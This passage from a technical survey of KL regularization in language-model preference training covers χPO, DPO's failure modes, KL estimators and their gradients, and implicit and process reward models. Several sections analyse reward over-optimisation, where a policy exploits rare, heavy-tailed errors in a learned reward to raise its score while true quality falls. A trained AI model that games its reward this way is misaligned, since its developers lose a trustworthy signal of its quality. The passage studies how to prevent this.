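*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) explains why the KL penalty does not provide the stronger, single-policy guarantee. Suppose a fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's outputs. On the outputs of a policy $\pi$, the average error can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. In the rare-output example, $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ is 100, so an error of 0.05 on reference samples can become an error of 5 on the policy's samples. A policy can therefore gain a lot of apparent reward with a KL divergence of 0.128 nats from the reference model.

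If the penalty is instead proportional to $C^\pi$, the policy's net gain from errors has a limit. For any value of $C^\pi$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}-\beta C^\pi\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible error. This is the main idea behind their method, *chi-squared preference optimisation* (χPO).

### Adding a chi-squared term

χPO penalises the chi-squared divergence as well as the KL divergence. If $w$ is the density ratio, the reward and the optimal policy are then related by

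$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(w+\log w)+\text{a constant for the prompt},$$

where DPO has only $\beta\log w$. The change to the training code is one line. It replaces each log-ratio in the DPO loss with $w+\log w$, and limits the resulting difference between two responses to a fixed range, since the ratio for a whole response can be astronomically large. The logarithm has to stay because with a pure chi-squared penalty the optimum can give some outputs a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward no longer holds there.

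For small ratios the logarithm dominates and the two methods behave alike. For large ratios $w$ dominates, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the largest ratio is of order $1+R/\beta$, instead of the $e^{R/\beta}$ that the KL penalty alone allows. With $R=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is 51 instead of $e^{50}$. The toy problem with $\beta=1$ gives a milder contrast:

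| Output | Reward | Ratio, KL only | Ratio, χPO | Probability, KL only | Probability, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.592 | 0.832 | 0.414 | 0.582 |
| B | 1 | 1.609 | 1.349 | 0.467 | 0.391 |
| C | 3 | 11.891 | 2.667 | 0.119 | 0.027 |

With χPO, the log-ratio is no longer the reward. The log-ratios of B and C differ by only 0.68, although their rewards differ by 2. Anyone who scores answers with a model trained this way has to use $w+\log w$ to recover the reward.

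Huang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ preference pairs and a suitable $\beta$, χPO's average reward falls short of any chosen policy $\pi$ by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can express, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $V$ bounds the differences in implicit reward. Only the comparison policy's own coefficient appears. The factor $e^{2R}$ reflects the cost of estimating large reward gaps from preference labels, and for $R=5$ it is already 22,000. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities nobody knows in advance, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose it from data. They also prove that the Bradley-Terry assumption matters, since no method can have a single-policy guarantee for arbitrary patterns of preference.

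The χPO paper illustrates DPO's weakness with four answers and $n=1{,}000$ preference pairs. The reference model gives 50 per cent of its probability to a safe answer with reward 0.5, 0.05 per cent to each of two rare answers, and the rest to an answer with reward 0. One rare answer has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner does not know which. In about 14 per cent of datasets, neither rare answer appears, and the learner may guess wrongly which one is better. DPO with $\beta=0.05$ then gives 96 per cent of the probability to the rare answer with reward 0, for a true average reward of 0.02. With the same $\beta$ and the same wrong guess, χPO gives 99 per cent to the safe answer, for a true average reward of 0.497.

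In this small case, a larger $\beta$ mostly fixes DPO's failure, with an average reward of 0.47 at $\beta=0.15$. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every $\beta$. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term does not give DPO a single-policy guarantee either, although it prevented likelihood displacement in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment.

### How quality falls as training continues

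*Over-optimisation* means that a model's score under a learned reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. To test for it, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the summaries. The table gives percentage win rates against a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
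| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

In the two-pass run, DPO peaked about halfway through the first pass and then got worse. With the usual settings of $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, the two methods perform equally well within the error bars, so χPO's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same $\beta$, because χPO adds another penalty to the full KL penalty. The evidence also comes from one small model on one task. Still, the hundredfold difference in the final row is hard to attribute to chance, and early stopping only helps DPO if someone notices the decline in time.

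### Where the penalty acts

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss contains only the log-ratios of the responses in the dataset and doesn't measure the KL divergence. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the resulting policy can have an infinite KL divergence from its reference model even if its implicit reward is almost exactly right on average over the reference model's outputs.

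Suppose the reference model splits nearly all its probability equally between two answers with equal rewards, and gives a third answer a probability of $e^{-40}$. Take $\beta=0.1$, and suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of the first two answers by 0.01. Their log-ratios are then both −0.1, and their total probability falls to 0.905. The remaining 9.5 per cent can all go to the third answer, which gives a KL divergence of 3.5 nats. If the reference model had given the third answer no probability, the divergence would be infinite. As with likelihood displacement, the shift does not change DPO's loss.

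Song and colleagues cite an earlier construction in which DPO selects a response that reinforcement learning gives no probability. Their own construction does not need the arbitrarily large error in the learned reward that the earlier one relied on. They prove that DPO succeeds in general only if the reference model covers *every* policy, meaning that the ratio of any policy's probability to the reference model's never exceeds some constant.

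Reinforcement learning samples from the policy during training, so the penalty applies to whatever the policy currently produces. If a reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the optimal policy cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues use this to show that coverage of policies within that KL distance is enough for a guarantee. The guarantee can be weak, because the error bound contains the largest ratio that any policy within that distance can reach, which they point out can be exponentially large. With $R'=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the distance is 100 nats. They conjecture that a KL penalty cannot provide a single-policy guarantee for reinforcement learning either.

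Their remedy for DPO, Hybrid Preference Optimization, keeps the DPO loss on the preference pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. (It is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method, although both groups shorten the name to HyPO.) The samples need no labels and no reward model. On the summarisation task, with GPT-4 as the judge, the results were:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
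|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Hybrid | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Hybrid | 50.5 | 49.0 |

On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled score was 30.7 with the hybrid and 28.4 with DPO. The hybrid still performed worse than PPO on summarisation, so the missing penalty explains only part of the difference between offline and online training. Song and colleagues suggest that PPO may do better because a separate reward model generalises better than an implicit reward.

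Moving probability to outputs outside the data can help. Song and colleagues construct a case with a linear model in which the best answer never appears in the dataset. DPO lowers the probability of every answer in the dataset and raises that of the best one, because the features of the observed answers are informative about it. So whether DPO's freedom away from the data helps or hurts depends on how well the model generalises, which the loss does not measure.

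### Errors with heavy tails

A penalty on samples from the policy does not settle what happens when the reward model greatly overrates a few outputs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how common large errors are. They write the learned reward as the true value plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$, and light-tailed otherwise.

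Suppose the error has a heavy tail under the reference model, exceeding $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy that produces outputs with errors above 1,000 in 1 per cent of its answers, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains about 20 in average reward with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. A policy that instead produces outputs with errors above a million once in 100,000 answers also gains about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. As the errors get larger and the answers containing them get rarer in this way, the KL divergence goes to zero while the reward stays high, and the true value need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues choose the probabilities slightly differently, so that the learned reward grows without limit while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

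When the error has a light tail, making extreme errors more common in the same way requires a large KL divergence. If the error exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, making errors above 1,000 occur in 1 per cent of answers requires 9.9 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value of the optimal policy grow without limit. For example, if both follow a standard normal distribution under the reference model, half of the apparent gain is real at any $\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimum raises the mean of each by 2, with a KL divergence of 4 nats.

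A chi-squared penalty handles the $1/t^2$ tail better than a KL penalty does. Both policies above have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so a policy cannot shrink the penalty to zero by exploiting rarer, larger errors. This protection fails for heavier tails, where the error's variance diverges faster. With a tail of $1/t^{1.5}$, the same construction sends the chi-squared divergence to zero as well.

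Kwa and colleagues tested which kind of tail real reward models have by scoring 30,000 random token sequences with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and with Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from Llama 2 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for adversarial sequences but found none that would make the exploit worthwhile. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

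These results do not show that a KL anchor is sufficient in practice, because the theorem also requires the error to be independent of the true value. Other researchers have observed over-optimisation with learned rewards, which the theorem would rule out if both of its conditions held. Kwa and colleagues think this over-optimisation occurs because the error depends on the true value. For example, if the error is large only for mediocre answers, selecting for very high scores selects mediocre answers, even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality.

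### Estimating the penalty from samples

All of this treats the KL divergence as a known number, but nobody can sum over every possible output, so training code estimates it from the policy's own samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that practitioners still follow, compares three ways of doing this. With $w=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for a sampled output or token, they are

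$$k_1=\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=\log w+\frac1w-1.$$

$k_1$ is the definition of the KL divergence without the average. It is unbiased, but it is noisy because it is often negative for single samples. $k_2$ is never negative and is close to the right value when the distributions are close. $k_3$ adds $1/w-1$ to $k_1$. This extra term usually cancels much of the noise, and it averages to zero over the policy's samples, so $k_3$ is unbiased. Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL divergence.

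| Estimator | Bias at 0.005 nats | Standard deviation | Bias at 0.5 nats | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| $k_2$ | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| $k_3$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

$k_3$ looks like the best choice here, but its advantage depends on $1/w$ staying moderate. For a token a thousand times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, $k_1$ is −6.9 and $k_3$ is 992. According to PyTorch's software documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy itself. On tokens from any other source, it does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

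According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners watch the KL curve during training and usually take a very large value to mean a bug or a broken model. The curve is a poor way to detect the rare-output problem. A batch of 50 samples from that policy has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of the rare outputs. In such a batch, $k_1$ averages −0.01 and $k_3$ averages almost exactly zero, while the true KL is 0.128.

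*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces this noise by calculating the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled text, instead of using only the sampled token. If the rare outputs all begin with a token that the reference model almost never uses there, the difference can be detected at the first position of every sample, including the ordinary ones. This method uses more memory because it needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

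### A good value with the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, meaning how it changes as the model's parameters change. The correct gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log w\;\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

Changing the parameters has two effects on the average. It changes the log-ratio of each output, and it changes how often the policy produces that output. When code differentiates an estimate on samples it has already drawn, it captures only the first effect. As *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows, the consequences differ sharply between the estimators:

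- Differentiating $k_1$ gives zero on average, so it adds noise and no penalty.
- Differentiating $k_2$ gives the correct gradient, although $k_2$ itself is biased.
- Differentiating $k_3$ gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, the divergence in the opposite direction.

The paper calls the effect of $k_3$ incidental because it comes entirely from the $1/w-1$ term, which Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by 2 would double the strength of the penalty without biasing the estimate.

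The direction matters because the two divergences have different optima. Under the opposite penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability of $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\lambda-r)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the toy problem's outputs were single tokens, this would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.23, 0.14 and 0.62. Output C's ratio to the reference model would be 62 instead of 11.9. The opposite divergence mainly penalises a policy for giving little probability to outputs that are common under the reference model, and only weakly penalises it for concentrating on a rare one. Differentiating $k_3$ therefore gives even less protection against large ratios than the intended objective does.

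Code that differentiates a separate penalty for each token makes a second error on longer outputs, even if it uses $k_2$. Each token affects which text follows, and so affects the KL divergence at later positions, but the code's gradient leaves out this effect.

Instead of differentiating a KL estimate, one can subtract it from the reward as a fixed number and have the reinforcement learning algorithm optimize the adjusted reward. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics.

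| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| $k_3$ | Loss | Opposite direction, token by token | Stable |

With $k_3$ in the reward, runs collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Shah and colleagues attribute this to high bias and variance. The bias may be so harmful because it turns bonuses into penalties. By the numbers above, a token that has become a thousand times rarer than under the reference model should get a bonus of $6.9\beta$, which would help make it more common again, but $k_3$ gives it a penalty of $992\beta$, which makes it rarer still.

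$k_1$ in the reward did better than the other stable option. At $\beta=0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the science questions. The correct gradient therefore helped both models, but in these experiments it did not consistently help more outside the training domain.

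The best implementation also depends on the kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trained language models that generate text by gradually filling in a passage, and found that only $k_2$ gave stable learning. The method estimates the ratio for the whole sequence, where the exponential in $k_3$ can become very large.

### What current recipes do

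Common reinforcement learning recipes differ in which KL estimator they use and whether they put it in the loss or the reward. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss, while REINFORCE++ and RLOO, two other algorithms without a separate value network, put $k_1$ in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an option in verl, a training library, that takes the penalty's value from $k_3$ and its gradient from $k_2$. If the samples come from the current policy, the value is unbiased and the gradient is correct for each token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) keeps the penalty but replaces the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy, similar to the soft updates in Trust Region DPO.

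Other recipes, including DAPO, drop the penalty. Shah and colleagues' results give some support for this when training uses the policy's latest samples, because smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher scores with both stable implementations. Those runs computed the reward by checking the final answer against the correct one. Such a reward lies between 0 and 1, so answers that make up 1 per cent of the policy's output can raise the average by at most 0.01, which makes the heavy-tailed exploit impossible. Removing the penalty also doesn't necessarily move the policy far from the reference model, as Meng and colleagues' measurements of DAPO showed.

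Neither reason applies to a learned reward with errors of unknown size, and Çağatan and Akgün's summarisation runs show how quickly a policy can exploit such a reward when nothing keeps the policy close to a reference model. Even with checkable answers, the penalty can help keep training stable. Large training systems often work asynchronously, generating samples with an older copy of the policy while they update the current one. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles this way, with samples up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a very weak one ($\beta=0.005$) stabilised it, whether they put $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss.

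## Can the ratio score outputs that the reference model rarely produces?

People use the log-ratio to choose among candidate answers, label preference data and reward individual steps of a solution. These uses require the log-ratio to be accurate for each output scored, whereas a KL penalty only requires it to be accurate on average over the policy's own outputs.

### An output missing from the data

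Suppose the reference model gives an output a probability of $10^{-6}$. A dataset of 100,000 pairs sampled from that model holds 200,000 responses, and there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them is this output. If the policy's probability for the missing output then rises from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, and the probabilities of all other outputs shrink by the same factor, the log-probability of each other output falls by about 0.001, while the log-ratio of the missing output rises from 0 to 6.9.

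The data barely constrain this. The DPO loss doesn't change, since every log-ratio in the dataset falls by the same amount. A supervised loss rises by 0.001 nats per example, and the KL divergence from the reference model rises by about 0.006 nats. Lowering the probability to $10^{-9}$ instead would change these values even less and give a log-ratio of −6.9. With $\beta=1$, the model could therefore predict that people prefer this output to an ordinary answer 99.9 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the time, and fit the data equally well.

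When an output is missing from the training data, its score depends on how the network generalises. Training on other outputs changes parameters that all outputs share, and this changes the missing output's probability. The resulting score may be good, but no training data confirm it. A separately trained reward model has the same problem, because it has no label for that output either. Comparing the two on identical data therefore shows how much error the log-ratio form itself adds.

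### Two reward models trained on the same data

An explicit reward model is a language model with an extra linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit models and DPO models on the same preference data and tested how often each ranked the preferred answer higher. On held-out data from the training dataset, the two did equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52 per cent of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90 per cent. Across five settings where the test data differed in distribution from the training data, the DPO models' accuracy dropped by 3 per cent on average and by 7 per cent at most.

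Most of those tests changed both the prompts and the source of the responses. In separate tests with Gemma-2B, Lin and colleagues changed only one at a time, either switching the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles or using responses from Llama 3. The implicit model did worse than the explicit model in both cases. The gap also affected training. After an initial round of DPO, Gemma-2B scored 10.1 on AlpacaEval. Two more rounds with labels from the implicit model raised this to 11.1, while two rounds with labels from the explicit model raised it to 13.9.

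An implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the log-ratio can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For a margin of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gives correct answers a total probability of $10^{-30}$, the log-ratio can rank them all correctly while the policy gives them a total probability of only $2\times10^{-26}$, too low for it to ever produce one in practice. The paper therefore rejects the popular explanation that implicit reward models perform poorly because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them.

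They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such cycles are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on correct and incorrect cycles ranked new pairs with 99.3 per cent accuracy, against 98.0 for the explicit version, but could not generate any correct cycles. So a ratio can score outputs that the reference model practically never produces. However, the training data contained many labelled cycles for other networks, so these outputs were of a familiar kind, though rare under the model.

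### Why wording affects the log-ratio

Razin and colleagues instead attribute this to a greater dependence on the particular words in an answer. They analyse one training step with the network's internal states held fixed, so that only the last layer learns. In an explicit model, the words of a new answer affect its score only through its internal state, and the step raises the score if that state is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's.

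In an implicit model, the change that training makes to a new answer's score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from the training answer. When the two tokens are the same, similarity to the preferred answer raises the new answer's score. When they differ but either would fit in the other's place, similarity can lower the score, because the tokens compete for probability. For example, training a model to prefer "Yes" can make "Certainly" less likely, although the two mean the same.

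They also prove that, for one-token answers and fixed internal states, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens is exactly 50 per cent however long training lasts. Under these conditions, the DPO loss on a pair depends only on the last-layer vectors of its two tokens, so training changes only the vectors of tokens in the training data. The log-ratio of any other token changes only through the normalising constant, which is the same for all tokens after a given prompt, so any two unseen tokens tie. An explicit model can still rank them correctly if its internal states separate good answers from bad ones. The theorem also assumes that both models can fit the training data perfectly. In real training the internal states do change, and new answers reuse familiar tokens, so the theorem doesn't predict how large this weakness is in practice.

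In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer four handwritten answers expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only 2 per cent of the time. A model that had failed to learn would be right half the time, so training had lowered the scores of the better paraphrases.

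The results on ordinary data are less one-sided. The table gives average percentage accuracy for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained either on general chat (UltraFeedback) or on mathematics (RewardMATH).

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
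| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues found that, after training on chat, the implicit models were ten points better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code, but they leave the reason to future work. None of the datasets in Lin and colleagues' main comparison was devoted to mathematics or code, which may be why they found the explicit model ahead almost everywhere. However, their move from Reddit to news also changed the subject, and the implicit model did worse there, so a new subject does not reliably favour the implicit model's log-ratio.

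The gap comes from building a score out of token probabilities, not from dividing by the reference model. Razin and colleagues also tested implicit models that used the log-probability alone, and found that the reference model did not explain the difference. SimPO's reward is also built from token probabilities, so it has the same weakness.

### Rewards for single steps

The log-ratio has an advantage that an ordinary explicit model lacks, which is that it splits into a score for every token. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and normally needs labels for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained a log-ratio on labels for whole solutions and then read the step scores from it. Let $q_t$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratio summed over the first $t$ tokens, and let $r$ be the implicit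 reward of the finished answer. Then

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,\,y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

This holds because the ratio for the remaining tokens averages 1 over the reference model's continuations. The partial sum is therefore a kind of average of the final reward over those continuations. If two continuations are equally likely and have rewards of 0 and 2, $q_t$ is 1.43 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, it is 1.97, almost the reward of the better continuation.

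The equation is true for any two language models, even untrained ones, because $r$ is the models' own log-ratio and not the true reward. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the score of the whole answer, but not that either is accurate.

In practice the scores worked well. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own solutions to mathematics problems, then used it to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three models, two of which were not the reference model. Averaged over the nine cases, the DPO version picked a correct solution 50.4 per cent of the time. A standard process reward model, which got its step labels by sampling many continuations from each step, picked one 47.8 per cent of the time on the same problems and took at least 38 times as much computation to develop. For solutions from Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 9.6 per cent for a single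 sample to 28.8 per cent for the best of 64.

The models that scored answers well did not necessarily solve problems well themselves. The DPO-trained model solved only 25.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 45.2 per cent for the original model. The KTO-trained model was the worst scorer, but it was the only one whose accuracy improved, to 46.6 per cent. Training can thus produce a useful ratio between two answers while lowering the probability of both.

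Scoring without the reference model did not reduce accuracy, and the untrained Llama model's log-probabilities alone reached 45.8 per cent. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the ratio can mislead when the reference model is already good. A correct step whose probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95 has a log-ratio of 0.05, while a wrong step whose probability rises from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ has a log-ratio of 2.3. The ratio measures how much training changed a step's probability, so it can be largest for steps that neither model is likely to produce. Yuan and colleagues argue that small rewards for steps the reference model already handles well help in reinforcement learning by preventing overtraining, but do not help when choosing among finished answers.

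### What labels on whole answers leave open

Training on whole answers determines only the total of the step scores. Scores of 1, 1 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 5, −4 and 2, because both add up to 3. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that step scores read from such a model can therefore reflect formatting or other accidental features of successful answers. The paper tests this on ProcessBench, where a reward model must find the first mistake in a solution whose format differs from that of the training solutions.

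Their remedy keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every position. They take the sum up to each token, divide it by the number of tokens so far, and train the result to predict whether the whole solution is correct. The table compares this prefix-trained model with two trained on whole answers and with Q-RM, an explicit model. The first pair of columns shows how accurately each one chooses among solutions from the model that also supplied the training data. The second pair shows the F1 score on ProcessBench, a combined measure of missed mistakes and false alarms.

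| Reward model | Choosing, Qwen3 0.6B | Choosing, Qwen3 8B | Mistakes, Qwen3 0.6B | Mistakes, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.3 | 46.7 | 27.8 | 42.4 |
| Log-ratio, outcome labels | 25.1 | 46.7 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| Log-ratio, trained on prefixes | 28.1 | 46.8 | 39.1 | 45.6 |
| Explicit (Q-RM) | 27.1 | 47.3 | 38.2 | 45.3 |

Training on prefixes raised the small model's F1 score by 13.7 points without new labels or any change to the form of the reward. Much of the log-ratio's apparent weakness on that test therefore came from what the training had left undetermined. The larger model gained only 3.4 points.

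PRIME, a method from 2025, addresses a different gap, the lack of labels on the policy's latest outputs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes how PRIME keeps training the implicit reward model during reinforcement learning, using the policy's current answers, each checked for correctness. New outputs therefore get labels soon after the policy begins to produce them. Gao and colleagues compared PRIME with GRPO using correctness rewards alone, averaging scores over five mathematics benchmarks. On Qwen3-8B, PRIME scored 34.4 and GRPO 33.5, but on Llama-3.2-3B, PRIME scored 9.2 and GRPO 9.8.

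Gao and colleagues update their own reward model in the same way. They also use it to score tokens that the policy could have chosen but didn't, excluding those with a probability below a threshold to avoid noise from the tail. This raised the average on Qwen3-8B from 36.3 to 37.7. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), which studies rewards for whole conversation turns, likewise cites poor generalisation as a weakness of token-level implicit rewards.

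### A strong model over a weak one

The two models in the ratio don't have to be a policy and its own reference model. In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) divided a stronger model's probabilities by those of a weaker model from the same family, using 221 pairs of Llama or Mistral models. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs that people have checked. The ratio ranked answers better when the two models were further apart on a test of chat quality. When the models were about equally good, accuracy was close to 50 per cent.

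In models trained by several rounds of DPO, the best denominator was usually the base model rather than the previous round's policy, which had been the actual reference. The closed form can explain this result, although Xu and colleagues regard it as a departure from the theory of implicit rewards. If every round optimises the same reward exactly, the rounds' log-ratios add up, as they do when training resets its reference, and their sum ranks answers the same way as one round's log-ratio. If the rounds also make independent errors, the signal grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the noise only to its square root, so using the base model as the denominator gives the better score.

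A wider gap between the two models can also add noise. For one Mistral model, the ratio of the DPO version to its supervised fine-tuned starting point scored 77.2, but the ratio of the DPO version to the base model scored only 71.9. The second log-ratio equals the first plus the log-ratio of the supervised fine-tuned model to the base model, which alone scored 67.0. The changes from supervised fine-tuning were a less accurate guide to quality than the changes from DPO.

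Putting instructions for the relevant subject in front of each prompt raised the ratio's score from 77.2 to 82.6, above the 80.4 of the best reward model trained from a Mistral of the same size. ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3, scored 90.4. Asking the DPO model directly which answer was better gave only 50.0, so the ratio captured information that the model's direct judgments did not. Xu and colleagues then used the ratio to label training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This raised the model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval2 from 22.9 to 40.7, compared with 55.2 using labels from ArmoRM. On ArenaHard, another chat benchmark, the ratio's labels led to a higher score than ArmoRM's, 37.4 against 30.6.

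### Longer answers, larger scores

An answer's log-probability falls with every token, so scoring by log-probability alone favours short answers. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes the part of this effect that the two models share, but the remainder still adds up over the answer and can favour longer or shorter answers, depending on the training run. If training has raised the log-probability of typical tokens by 0.02 nats each, a 200-token answer scores 4 and a 400-token answer of the same quality scores 8. If likelihood displacement has instead lowered it by 0.02 nats each, the scores are −4 and −8, so the shorter answer scores higher.

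Dividing by the number of tokens, as Gao and colleagues do, makes typical answers comparable but changes what the score means. Suppose a 10-token answer and a 100-token answer each contain one decisive token that adds 3 nats to the score, and the other tokens add nothing. The two answers have equal rewards under the KL-regularised objective, but after division the shorter one scores 0.3 and the longer one 0.03. Subtracting the average change per token on typical answers from each token's score would remove the drift without shrinking the decisive token's contribution as length grows, but only if the drift is about the same everywhere. Yuan and colleagues avoided the sum by giving the whole answer the score of its lowest-scoring step, although a longer solution has more chances of containing a low-scoring step.

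Without a correction, the bias can pass into a model trained on the labels. When Xu and colleagues used safety instructions for every prompt, training made the model's answers on AlpacaEval2 50 per cent longer. Its win rate was 44.7 per cent, or 30.0 per cent after correcting for length. With instructions suited to each prompt, answers grew by 17 per cent.

### Text far from both models

The ratio can also show whether a text resembles the fine-tuning data. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on one kind of text and treated a low ratio of fine-tuned to pre-trained probability as a sign of unfamiliar input. Their score is the chance that a random unfamiliar text is rated less familiar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In telling newsgroup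 posts from sentences of film reviews, the ratio scored 1.00 with Llama-7B, while the fine-tuned model's log-probability scored 0.008. The log-probability was almost always higher for the unfamiliar film sentences because they are much shorter.

This was an easy case, since *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reports near-perfect detection from distances between a pre-trained model's internal states, with no fine-tuning and no ratio. Detection was harder for questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues had models specialised in mathematics or law answer questions from outside their field, and computed the ratio for each answer given its question, the same quantity used as the implicit reward. This ratio scored between 0.74 and 0.99 with the mathematics model, but between 0.005 and 0.39 with the law model, worse than guessing on all three sets of questions. Computing the ratio for the answer without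 its question worked better for the law model, with scores from 0.89 to 0.99.

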